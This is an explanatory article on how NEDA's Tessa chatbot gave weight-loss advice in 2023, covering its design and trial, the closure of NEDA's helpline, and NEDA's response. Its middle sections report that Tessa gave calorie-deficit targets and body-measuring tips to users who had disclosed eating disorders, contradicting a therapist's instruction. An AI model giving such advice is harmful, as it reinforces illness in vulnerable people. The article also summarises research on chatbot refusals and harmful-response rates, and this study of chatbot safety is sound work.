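# The Tessa chatbot's weight-loss advice and its suspension by the National Eating Disorders Association in 2023

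## What Tessa was, and why NEDA was turning to it

In late May 2023 Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), gave weight-loss advice to people who had told it they had an eating disorder. The activist Sharon Maxwell and the psychologist Alexis Conason published its responses to them, and NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May. Two days later NEDA closed its helpline, where staff and volunteers had answered calls, texts and online messages since 1999. NEDA had planned to offer Tessa after the helpline closed.

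NEDA is the largest US nonprofit devoted to eating disorders. It funds research and offers information, an online screening questionnaire and referrals to treatment. The US National Institute of Mental Health's leaflet *Eating Disorders* describes these disorders as serious illnesses that severely disturb how a person eats, often with a fixation on weight, body shape or control over food. The best known are anorexia (self-starvation) and bulimia (bingeing followed by purging). According to estimates in KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, about 9% of Americans have an eating disorder at some point in their lives, and these illnesses kill more than 10,000 Americans a year. Only about one in five people with an eating disorder ever gets formal treatment, a gap that Tessa's developers wanted to narrow.

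Much of the later dispute over Tessa concerns the difference between rule-based and generative chatbots. A rule-based chatbot chooses its replies from text that people wrote in advance. A generative chatbot composes new replies with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, so nobody approves each reply beforehand. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off as Tessa's developers saw it. People who write a rule-based chatbot's script control every reply but cannot foresee everything a user will type. A generative chatbot converses more freely, but building one requires large curated databases and considerable technical skill.

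Tessa asked one user what she could tell herself to avoid harmful comparisons, and she wrote that she would look for the good things she had in common with others. Tessa replied with a line its developers had written for that point in the conversation: "Okay, keep challenging your thoughts when you compare yourself to others unrealistically." In May 2023, Maxwell asked it an open question about how it supported people with eating disorders and got a list of ideas that included resources for "healthy eating habits". NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later attributed the problem to a software change that let Tessa generate new answers, KFF Health News reported.

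### The Body Positive course

The developers had set out to build a rule-based chatbot, with funding from NEDA in 2018. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and C. Barr Taylor, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, guided the work, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. Their team already had a course to put into the chatbot, an online prevention programme called Student Bodies. It was based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. In earlier studies the programme had improved women's body image and weakened their wish to be thin, and it worked better when a human moderator gave feedback and encouragement.

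Moderators were also the obstacle to expanding the program. They spent more than 45 minutes with participants, the medical news site MDedge reported, and nobody was going to pay for that nationwide. The team hoped a chatbot could provide some of the encouragement instead. X2AI, a private company now called Cass, supplied the software, a version of which also ran a general mental-health chatbot named Tess.

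The resulting course, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* gives their length as about ten minutes each. The developers wrote the course for women between 18 and 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Tessa opened the conversations in a fixed order and suggested two a week, so a diligent user finished in about a month. They covered the thin ideal, media literacy, comparisons with other people, healthy eating, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. The messages were short enough for a phone screen, ideally no more than 160 characters, with emojis and occasional infographics. The introduction warned users that no person was moderating in real time and that some replies might seem off.

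Two parts of Tessa, both from X2AI, went beyond a plain script. A crisis module looked for phrases such as "hurting myself" and, if it found one, asked about suicide and offered a crisis hotline. A proprietary algorithm sorted users' comments into positive, negative and unsure so that Tessa could send the matching version of a scripted reply. Chan and colleagues therefore called their chatbot a "hybrid model". *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* makes the stronger claim that chatbots like Tessa are "not truly rule-based", and cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence.

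That evidence is weak, because a fully scripted chatbot can also give a wrong reply when its author did not foresee a user's answer, and an algorithm that sorts comments does not write replies. The developers' descriptions of the program they built indicate that a person wrote every line it could send.

### The randomized trial

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Taylor and their colleagues then tested the course on 700 women whom a questionnaire had identified as at high risk. They published the results as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), online in December and in a journal issue the following March. They randomly assigned 352 women to get access to the chatbot and 348 to a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months. The women were 21 years old on average, and about 85% of them were white.

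One of the two main outcomes was concern about weight and shape, which is known to raise the risk of an eating disorder. These concerns fell further in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, with an effect size of d = -0.20 at three months and -0.19 at six. The statistic d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, and a negative value here means that the chatbot group improved more. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, though it is a respectable one for about 80 minutes of automated conversation. If the changes follow a bell curve, a woman picked at random from the chatbot group would show more improvement than one picked from the waiting list about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the course had no effect. Both results were statistically significant by the usual standard (p below 0.05), but only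 narrowly, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04.

The other positive result sounds much larger. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, the practical benefit depends on how many women would have stayed well anyway. If 80 in 100 on the waiting list had stayed well, their odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by 2.13 gives about 8.5 to 1, or roughly 90 in 100. If 95 in 100 had stayed well without help, the same ratio would mean only two or three more stayed well. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, run from 1.37 to 4.11 at three months and from 1.26 to 3.59 at six. The researchers wrote only that the chatbot "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders.

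The researchers found that the chatbot made no difference to how far women had taken thinness as their own ideal, which was the second main outcome, or to depression or anxiety. Overall symptoms of disordered eating fell more in the chatbot group at three months (d = -0.29), but by six months the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sat on NEDA's research advisory council, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary". Because the trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, it could test whether the course was better than no course, but not whether it was better than a leaflet, a website or a conversation with a volunteer.

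The larger limit is that the evidence for Tessa came from women who were worried about their bodies but did not appear to have an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues report that the team screened volunteers and turned away anyone who appeared to have one, even a mild one. The team gave those women information on finding treatment, including how to reach NEDA's human-staffed helpline.

NEDA did not keep to that division. In early 2022 Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA had agreed to offer the chatbot on its website to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at high risk. She called it "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen". Tessa went online that February, available to anyone who visited the site.

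NEDA's later account of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the published trial. In May 2023, Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* reported a NEDA spokesperson's statement that 700 women had tested Tessa between November 2021 and 2023, and that 375 of them had rated it 100% helpful. The trial offered the chatbot to only 352 women, and its results were out by the end of 2021. Perhaps NEDA was counting later users. Either way, a helpfulness rating is not evidence that the program was safe for people who were already ill.

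### The end of the helpline

The helpline did a different job from Tessa. It relied on many volunteers, a lot of whom had recovered from eating disorders. A few paid "helpline associates" trained and supervised them, and took over when a conversation became an emergency. NEDA counted 69,718 requests for help in 2022, according to Gizmodo. The number of individuals was probably lower than the nearly 70,000 people often cited in news reports, because volunteers described many users who came back repeatedly.

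Demand for the helpline had risen 107% since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and contacts about suicide, self-harm and child protection had nearly tripled, according to Abbie Harper, one of the helpline's associates, in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). The helpline could not keep up. NPR found that it did not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and that replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days, in a story carried by WHYY as *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

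Staff and management agreed that this was untenable but disagreed about what to do. By Harper's account, the associates petitioned in the summer of 2022 for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion, but not for more money. Around Thanksgiving they asked NEDA to recognize a union. NEDA refused, and they petitioned the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections. The NLRB's case page, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), lists five eligible voters and a 17 March 2023 tally of four votes for Local 1101 of the Communications Workers of America, none against and one void ballot. The board certified the union on 27 March.

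Staff and volunteer counts vary by source. NEDA told NPR that it had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any time. Harper's figures, which Vice used, were six staff, a couple of supervisors and up to 200 volunteers. She wrote elsewhere that four associates lost their jobs. The board's figure of five is the most reliable count of associates, since it comes from the list of people entitled to vote.

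On 31 March, four days after the certification, NEDA's board chair, Geoff Craddock, told staff on a call that NEDA was winding down the helpline, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". NPR obtained a recording of the call. The same day, NEDA told current and former volunteers by email that it would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology".

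In the email, NEDA's managers gave legal risk as a main reason. They wrote that federal and state rules now made NEDA a "mandated reporter", an organisation that must notify the authorities when it learns of dangers such as child abuse. That changed how the helpline had to train and work, and it raised insurance premiums. NEDA's leaders also argued that the helpline had never been designed for emergencies, and that more and more of the people who wrote in were suicidal or in medical danger. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, told NPR that the volunteers "don't have crisis training" and that people in crisis should call 988, the national suicide and crisis line. She called the waits of a week or more "frankly unacceptable in 2023". NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the decision.

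Harper called the closure "union busting, plain and simple". The associates had organized, won their vote and lost their jobs within two weeks, and they had asked NEDA to fix the problems it cited as reasons for closing the helpline. Meisenzahl reported in *The American Prospect* Harper's complaint that the staff had struggled to get NEDA to provide better training for conversations with suicidal callers. Smolar's point about untrained volunteers therefore also supports the staff's case for better training.

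The dates alone do not show whether NEDA closed the helpline because of the union. The surge in demand began well before the union did, and a small charity might have closed an overloaded service even without a union. But NEDA had known of the organizing drive since the previous autumn, so even a decision made months before the vote could have been a response to it. Evidence of when the board first chose to close the helpline would help, but NEDA's spokesperson, Sarah Chase, would not give Gizmodo more detail on the timing.

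No ruling settled it either. The union filed a charge with the NLRB on 3 April, alleging unlawful discharge, refusal to bargain and changes made without negotiation (NLRB's *NEDA*, 2023). An individual filed another on 8 May, alleging unlawful discipline (a separate docket, also titled NLRB's *NEDA*, 2023). The board approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May, and neither docket gives a reason. The likely reason is that the workers had chosen to negotiate severance pay, as Keith Hogarty, the union's organizer, told Meisenzahl. A loss at the board would have left them with nothing, and Hogarty expected that if they won, NEDA would take them back and then dismiss them again lawfully. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of whether the charges had merit.

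### Whether Tessa was a replacement

By May, NEDA was describing its plans differently. Chase told Gizmodo that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline" but "simply a different program". Vice received much the same statement. Chase also said at one point that Tessa was not AI, although NEDA's own press materials described it as AI.

The denial was a fair description of the software. Body Positive was a course with a beginning and an end, and Fitzsimmons-Craft told Vice that it was "an entirely different service" from talking to somebody. She had told NPR that users should not expect the "listening ear" that the helpline had perhaps offered. But Craddock had spoken of a transition to Tessa, and helpline volunteers were invited to become "testers" of the chatbot. A person who came to NEDA for help after 1 June would have found Tessa and no helpline. By late May the telephone number already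 led to a recording, and the online chat with volunteers was days from closing. The only way NEDA kept for people to reach a human being was a crisis text service, which a separate nonprofit, Crisis Text Line, ran under contract.

Chase, of NEDA, told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", and Fitzsimmons-Craft, its developer, told NPR that it "can't go off the rails". Reporters who tried the public version that month immediately found how limited it was. Gizmodo's reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly" and got no reply to either. A message about self-harm did trigger the crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. When the reporter then asked why Tessa had ignored the earlier messages, it replied "That is good to hear" and introduced itself again.

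## What Tessa told its users, and why the advice was dangerous

Later that month other users got much fuller answers. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who was recovering from anorexia, posted an account of her conversation with Tessa on Instagram on 29 May. Tessa's reply to her first question mentioned "healthy eating habits", so she asked for tips on them. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she also asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder".

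Tessa said yes and suggested that Maxwell lose one to two pounds a week through a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It recommended that she count calories and weigh and measure herself weekly, and it mentioned measuring with skinfold calipers, which pinch the skin to estimate body fat. When Maxwell replied that she had owned a pair while she was ill, Tessa suggested where to buy them, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). In a post quoted in CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, Maxwell wrote that Tessa also pointed out that society has unrealistic beauty standards.

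Maxwell mentioned her eating disorder when she asked Tessa about weight loss, and Tessa answered the question anyway. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* overstates this by describing the chatbot as trying to "needle" her into losing weight, since she raised the subject herself.

Alexis Conason, a New York psychologist who treats eating disorders, saw Maxwell's post and spent about fifteen minutes typing the kinds of things her own clients say to Tessa. She wrote that she had gained weight and hated her body, and that her doctor wanted her to lose weight but her therapist said she couldn't focus on that because she had an eating disorder. When she asked if Tessa could help, it replied, "Yes, there are healthy ways to lose weight that won't harm your health," as quoted in YourTango's *A Woman Who Tested An Eating Disorder Helpline's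 AI Chatbot* (2023). When Conason asked how many calories to cut, Tessa gave her the same weekly target and deficit that Maxwell had reported. It also recommended consulting a dietitian or healthcare provider, according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023).

Jamie Drago, who worked for an eating-disorder treatment company, got a similar figure from Tessa, with a slightly lower upper limit. It is unclear whether she had told Tessa about an eating disorder.

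### What the screenshots establish

The evidence is best for Conason's conversation because she posted screenshots. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023) and People's *National Eating Disorders Association Takes Down AI Chatbot* (2023) both quote the weight-loss target and calorie deficit from them. Drago gave The Daily Dot a screenshot of her result.

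Maxwell's post described the conversation in her own words, and a NEDA vice president publicly called it a lie before seeing her screenshots. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Tessa's developer, later reviewed the conversation and concluded that Tessa appeared to be giving AI-generated ad-libs, including diet and weight advice that her team had not written, according to WMAR 2 News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023). Her conclusion is good evidence for Maxwell's account because she had a strong reason to defend the program. The details about the calipers depend more on Maxwell's account, since the news reports attribute them to her.

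Conason knew what she was looking for, so her test is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have received diet advice. But it shows that Maxwell's result was not an isolated case. Maxwell noted that outsiders could not tell how many Tessa users had received such answers, Gizmodo reported.

### Why ordinary advice was dangerous here

The advice was dangerous partly because many of Tessa's users were likely to be ill or at risk, even if they never mentioned it. NEDA had agreed to offer the chatbot to visitors who screened positive for an eating disorder.

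For those users, Tessa was recommending behaviors that overlap with the illness. NEDA's *Information about Eating Disorders* lists preoccupation with weight loss, calories and dieting among the common warning signs. Repeated weighing and measuring, which clinicians call body checking, is also a symptom. It can briefly reassure a person, but it keeps their attention on their body and makes them more likely to check again. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, told The New York Times that part of treatment is learning to trust "internal wisdom" about eating, whereas calorie counting relies on external rules. Conason compared the advice to telling an alcoholic that a few drinks are fine.

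A patient in successful treatment might also send Conason's opening message. Weight gain can be a sign that treatment is working, she told the newspaper, and patients can find it very hard to tolerate. Dieting at that point would work against the treatment. A higher body weight would not have made dieting safe either, since fewer than 6% of people with eating disorders are diagnosed as "underweight", according to a figure Well+Good attributes to the National Association of Anorexia Nervosa and Associated Disorders.

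The calorie figure was especially dangerous for people who already ate too little. A deficit is the gap between what a person eats and what the body uses, so these people were already running one. But Tessa told Drago to reduce her daily intake by a set amount, and The Daily Dot also describes Tessa's answer to Conason as a cut from what she was currently eating. That advice makes sense only if the person eats about as much as she needs, and nothing in the reported exchanges suggests that Tessa asked about this. For a woman who had already halved her food, the upper end of the range could take away nearly everything that was left. People also pointed out that the wording could lead a user to mistake the size of the cut for the amount to eat.

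Maxwell and Conason had both told Tessa about an eating disorder. Conason had also passed on her therapist's instruction, which Tessa contradicted under NEDA's name. Conason told Well+Good that NEDA's endorsement could give people "the green light" to continue what were essentially eating-disorder behaviours. Maxwell said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the tips resembled what she had heard on Weight Watchers at the age of ten, and she blamed such advice for setting off her disorder.

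### The figures on dieting and risk

NEDA's own educational material has cited the finding that teenagers who diet moderately are five times as likely to develop an eating disorder as those who do not diet, and that extreme dieters are 18 times as likely. The numbers come from *Onset of adolescent eating disorders* (Patton, Selzer and colleagues, 1999), which followed nearly 2,000 students, aged 14 or 15 at the start, from 44 secondary schools in Victoria, Australia. The students answered questions every six months for up to three years, and the researchers graded their dieting by how much they counted calories, ate smaller meals and skipped meals.

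Both ratios apply only to girls. Severe dieters had almost a 1 in 5 chance of developing an eating disorder within a year, compared with about 1 in 40 for moderate dieters and less than 1 in 500 for girls who did not diet. But only 8% of girls dieted severely, while 60% dieted moderately, and about two thirds of the new cases came from the moderate dieters.

The exact ratios are less reliable than their fame suggests. Only 33 girls developed a disorder during the follow-up, and 97% of them had been dieting at the previous survey, which leaves about one case among the non-dieters. With so few cases in that group, the ratios could easily have come out much higher or lower. The study also defined a disorder broadly. A girl counted as a case if she met two of the diagnostic criteria for anorexia or bulimia, and all the new cases were partial forms of bulimia.

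An observational study cannot show by itself that dieting caused the disorder, even when it shows that dieting came first and that the two are strongly linked. The girls chose whether to diet, and whatever made them unhappy with their bodies might have led to both the dieting and the disorder. Patton and colleagues accounted for psychiatric symptoms, which raised the risk separately, but they conceded that girls who dieted severely might already have been falling ill.

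The study concerned teenagers who did not yet have an eating disorder, so it does not show how much Tessa's advice would have hurt an adult who had one. Its results can be read in two ways, and both suggest the advice was dangerous. If dieting helps cause eating disorders, Tessa was encouraging a cause. If severe dieting is an early sign of a disorder, a request for diet help on NEDA's website was a reason for concern, and Tessa responded to it with a calorie target.

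### Objections

Tessa gave ordinary weight-loss advice to people who had come to an eating-disorder charity. For them it could be dangerous, just as aspirin is for someone with a bleeding ulcer. Maxwell granted that the advice might sound harmless to most listeners, and doctors often say much the same, as Conason acknowledged. This explains why Tessa's answers could look acceptable to someone outside the field.

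The testers' requests for diet tips don't excuse Tessa's answers, because a wish to lose weight is a common part of eating disorders, and such requests were about the most predictable thing NEDA's visitors would type. NEDA later blamed "bad actors", according to the headline of TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, but neither woman needed an elaborate trick. Drago told The Daily Dot that she was shocked nobody had thought to block such requests.

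Tessa's suggestion that Conason see a dietitian had some value, because a professional might have noticed what the chatbot missed. But it came with a number she could act on that evening, and she had already told Tessa what her therapist thought. Harmful answers often include such warnings. In an August 2023 report that Well+Good describes, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that AI chatbots produced harmful eating-disorder content 23% of the time, and that 94% of those responses carried a warning.

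A more serious objection is that clinicians disagree. Christine Byrne, a dietitian who treats eating disorders, told Well+Good that the medical community still debates whether people with an eating disorder can safely pursue weight loss. Byrne, Maxwell and Conason all oppose dieting, so press coverage of Tessa leaned heavily towards one side of that debate. Conason's statement to WMAR 2 News that there is "no healthy and sustainable way" to encourage intentional weight loss is one position in this unsettled debate.

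Someone who thinks that some patients can combine supervised weight loss with recovery could still regard Tessa's advice as reckless. A clinician can assess a patient first, watch for relapse and stop the diet if it goes badly, whereas Tessa gave a target to a stranger after a few lines of text.

There is no documented case of a user injured by the advice. The closest evidence comes from Joanna Kandel, chief executive of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, who told The New York Times that her organisation's helpline had received calls from people who were very upset by their interactions with Tessa. Maxwell wrote that if she had used Tessa when she was most ill, she would not have sought help and would not be alive, but that is her judgement of what would have happened. The lack of documented injuries is only mildly reassuring, because nobody appears to have followed up Tessa's users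 and it would be hard to trace a relapse to one conversation.

### General-purpose chatbots

People with eating disorders also ask questions of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which aren't limited to an eating-disorder course. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) posed as ten invented adolescents, aged 10 to 15, and asked ChatGPT and Claude about food, weight and appearance. Two of the ten were underweight and wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret. The chatbots discouraged drastic measures and told the adolescents to talk to trusted adults and health professionals, but they gave advice without first asking for more information and often presented weight management as part of being healthy. The researchers ran these conversations in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe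 models that are now very old.

*Beyond Simulations*, a comparison of later chatbots on mental-health prompts, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 18% of eating-disorder prompts, GPT-5.1 to 58% and GPT-5.2 to 54%. Ash, a specialised mental-health chatbot, gave harmful responses to 8.4%. The prompts were meant to draw out dangerous content, so these are not the rates an ordinary user would see, and OpenAI has released newer models since. Still, the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is a reason not to assume that each new model will be safer on this subject than the last.

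In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens when a user discloses an eating disorder. They combined statements about the user with requests about food to make 11,712 prompts, such as "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" They gave these to three small models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). Disclosure often changed the response. When the user asked an ordinary question but mentioned an eating disorder, or gave a misleading reason for asking, Gemma refused 94% of the time and the other two refused a little under half the time. When the user asked for something restrictive without any such background, all three usually complied.

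An eating-disorder clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the answers and judged only 44.7% of them safe. The automatic count may overstate Qwen's refusals, since in the clinician's sample it refused none of the 45 prompts that contained a disclosure or a misleading reason. Refusal is also an odd goal in some of these cases, because a person with anorexia who asks whether she can eat butter might be better off with a kind answer than with none. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted similarly said that a good response has to balance safety with empathy.

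Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can help people with eating disorders. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), 26 people with eating disorders talked for ten days to a chatbot researchers had built on a language model to support recovery. They felt empowered by discussing their experiences with it, but the researchers still had concerns about its safety. *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* found that ChatGPT was strong at giving information in bulimia scenarios but weaker at practical help.

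Most of these experiments measure what a chatbot writes, not what a person then does. In *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, Burton reports that Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, made this point about a study of AI diet plans for teenagers. Raeside said the young people she works with often check a chatbot's output against other information, so a bad meal plan does not mean that someone will follow it exactly.

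## How NEDA responded, from denial to withdrawal

NEDA first responded publicly to Maxwell on 29 May, when Sarah Chase commented "this is a flat out lie" under Maxwell's Instagram post. NEDA had announced Chase as its vice president for communication and marketing that January, and she had recently assured Gizmodo that Tessa could not go off script.

Chase then asked for screenshots, and Maxwell sent them. Maxwell told The Daily Dot that Chase deleted her comments afterwards, and Gizmodo reports that Chase briefly apologized first. A screenshot held by The Daily Dot confirms Chase's original comment, but the order of later events comes mainly from Maxwell's account.

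Chase's mistake is understandable, because Maxwell's story would have been impossible if Tessa could send only prewritten lines. But Chase could have asked for the screenshots before accusing Maxwell, who was in recovery from anorexia, of lying.

NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, two days before the helpline was due to close. Michigan Public reported that this was less than 24 hours after Maxwell provided the screenshots. NEDA wrote in an Instagram notice that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program" and would stay offline "until further notice" during "a complete investigation". NEDA thanked the people who had reported the problem.

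NEDA also turned off comments on its Instagram posts and removed a blog post about Tessa from its website. Turning off comments may have spared NEDA some abuse, but it also took away an obvious place for other users to report what Tessa had told them.

### Policies, algorithms and bugs

Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, sent statements to several news outlets that day. She told Gizmodo that the weight-loss language was "against our policies and core beliefs as an eating disorder organization". Her claim is credible, since NEDA's educational material treats a preoccupation with calories and dieting as a warning sign. But a policy against diet advice protects users only if somebody checks what the chatbot sends them, and Thompson did not describe any checks.

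She told The Daily Dot that Tessa was an "algorithmic program" and "not a highly functional AI system". Every computer program is algorithmic, so this does little to establish whether Tessa picked its replies from a script or wrote its own. A few days earlier, a NEDA spokesperson had been more specific, telling Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways". Conason's screenshots showed Tessa giving diet advice, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless somebody had scripted the advice.

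Thompson also said NEDA would keep Tessa offline until it could fix the "bug" and the "triggers" behind the advice. The word "bug" suggests a defect in a program that was otherwise working as intended. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, later said the company had deliberately enabled Tessa to generate answers, in which case the problem began with a design decision.

### How many people had used Tessa

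Thompson told Vice that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that "until yesterday we hadn't seen that kind of commentary or interaction". The Washington Times (2023) reprinted her statement.

It is unclear whom Thompson was counting. Gizmodo noted that the developers' 2022 paper covered 2,409 people who had used the chatbot after seeing advertisements on social media, which is close to her figure. If she meant those people, their experience is weak evidence about the website in 2023, because they had used the developers' scripted version.

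Later that week Thompson gave a higher total, 5,289 people, in an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). New users cannot explain the increase, since Tessa was already offline. NEDA does not seem to have explained either number, but a reasonable guess is that the first covered only visitors to its website and the second added the study participants. Subtracting 2,409 from 5,289 leaves 2,880, which fits "more than 2,500".

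Whichever figure is right, NEDA's claim that it "hadn't seen" such replies is weak evidence that there were none unless someone was looking for them. For the 2022 paper, researchers reviewed more than 52,000 user comments to find inappropriate responses and technical glitches. Thompson did not mention a similar review of conversations on the website. NEDA had also passed on a complaint about Tessa's snack advice in October 2022, and Cass said that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer in early 2023. NPR reported, in the story carried by WHYY, that the developers' studies had shown the chatbot could miss red flags, such as a user planning to starve herself, and might inadvertently reinforce harmful behavior.

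Maxwell noted that outsiders could not count the affected users. People with access to the logs could have, and Thompson told VentureBeat that "off messaging" had occurred 0.1% of the time in over 25,000 messages.

That comes to about 25 messages. If a typical affected user received two or three of them, roughly ten people got the advice, including the three known to have published or shared it. But Tessa must have handled more than 25,000 messages in its lifetime, because the study participants alone had written twice as many comments. Thompson did not say which period the 25,000 messages covered or how anyone had identified the bad ones.

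The percentage is also a poor measure of the danger. Most messages in a course on body image wouldn't prompt a chatbot to recommend a diet, so including them lowers the rate. How often Tessa gave diet advice to people who brought up losing weight would be more useful to know, but nobody has published that figure. Maxwell, Conason and Drago all got such advice, whereas the Gizmodo reporter who typed "I want to be thin so badly" got no reply.

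HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) quotes Thompson as writing that NEDA did not consider harmful messages acceptable even 0.1% of the time.

### The "bad actors" claim

Thompson also blamed the advice on "bad actors" who had tricked the chatbot, according to TheWrap, and told HuffPost that Tessa had been "attacked". The claim came from Cass, which ran the software and could see its traffic. It reported a 600% surge, along with "various forms of nefarious activity".

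News coverage offers an innocent explanation for the surge. Thompson dated it to "last week", when NPR, Vice and Gizmodo all ran stories about NEDA closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot. Readers could try Tessa on NEDA's website, and some of the reporters did so themselves. Such coverage would be expected to increase traffic and bring plenty of odd messages from curious people. Some visitors may well have been malicious, but neither Thompson nor Rauws gave the press an example of what those visitors had typed.

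The claim fits the known conversations badly. Maxwell opened by asking "How do you support folks with eating disorders?", an ordinary question for that website, and it was Tessa that brought up healthy eating. Conason began by describing her weight gain and her therapist's advice against trying to lose weight.

In the reported exchanges, neither woman used the usual methods of tricking a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions, asking it to play a character or disguising the request. They were testing Tessa rather than seeking help, but a chatbot on NEDA's website had to be able to handle messages like theirs.

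In his statement to HuffPost, Rauws thanked the people who had "tested the service out of concern" and distinguished them from others whose behavior had nothing to do with eating disorders. So Cass was not accusing Maxwell or Conason of an attack. Thompson blurred that distinction by presenting the harmful replies as the result of the attack.

An attacker can change the answers a chatbot gives to other users if it learns from its conversations, but Chase had told Gizmodo that Tessa "isn't learning as it goes". If she was right, trickery could explain only the replies that the attackers themselves received. Thompson also told TheWrap that, according to Rauws, Cass was still trying to determine how the content had got through, so Thompson was offering the explanation before anyone had found the cause.

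### The "conflated" decisions

The helpline closed on 1 June as planned, leaving NEDA without its volunteers or the chatbot. The next day the helpline workers' union, Helpline Associates United, asked the eating-disorder community to redirect its money and time to nonprofits "committed to advocating for all people with eating disorders". The statement appears in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023).

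Thompson meanwhile denied that NEDA had ever intended Tessa to replace the helpline. She told VentureBeat that "conflated reporting" had started the confusion, and that NEDA had "business reasons" for closing the helpline and had been evaluating the matter for three years. *AI chatbot taken down after it gives 'harmful advice'* (Sankaran, 2023) quotes her saying much the same to The Register.

On 7 June she gave a somewhat different account. She said "the two separate decisions may have become conflated" in NEDA's own "attempt to share important news", and added that NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could provide the same human connection as the helpline.

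This was closer to the truth than blaming reporters, but it still understated what NEDA had announced in March. Thompson's email to volunteers on 31 March described "the changes from the Helpline to Tessa and our expanded website" as "an evolution, not a revolution". Craddock, the board chair, told staff the same day to expect a transition to Tessa. Readers could reasonably conclude from these announcements that Tessa was taking over from the helpline.

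Thompson's position has some merit. NEDA had put Tessa online more than a year before it announced the helpline's closure, so the two projects had separate origins, and the March email contained no promise that a chatbot would be as good as a person. But critics were mostly asking where people would go when the helpline closed, and in March NEDA's answer had included Tessa.

NEDA did not document the three-year evaluation, which weakens it as evidence. If it took place, NEDA began considering the closure in about 2020, well before the staff tried to unionize. But NEDA could have been evaluating the service without having decided to close it, and Thompson's statement does not give a date for that decision.

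### Apologies and regret

Both organizations apologized, Michigan Public reported. Rauws wrote to HuffPost that "even one message is too many" and apologized for what had happened.

Thompson's later expression of regret, emailed to NPR, was much vaguer. She wrote that NEDA regretted that some of its decisions had "disappointed members of the eating disorders community", but she did not name the decisions or call them wrong. She added that limited resources force difficult choices. That may be a fair defence of closing an overloaded helpline, but it is a weaker defence of leaving a chatbot on a website without checking its answers, since the developers had already shown what a review would involve.

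With the helpline closed and the chatbot offline, Monika Ostroff asked NEDA, "what are you doing with all those people?" Ostroff runs an eating-disorder association in Massachusetts and had made the October 2022 complaint. Thompson answered that NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, and was developing new online and in-person programs.

### NEDA since 2023

Tessa does not appear to have returned. Thompson had told VentureBeat that NEDA would relaunch it once everything was "ironed out", and she promised TheWrap that it would stay off the website until NEDA was confident the problem could not recur. In October 2026 the menus on NEDA's home page listed neither a chatbot nor a helpline.

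NEDA does not appear to have published the investigation it promised either. The only release from May to December 2023 listed on its *Press Contact* page is about a new chief executive. NEDA may have completed an investigation privately. Thompson told reporters some of what NEDA had learned from Cass, but not how many users had received the advice or whether anybody had tried to contact them.

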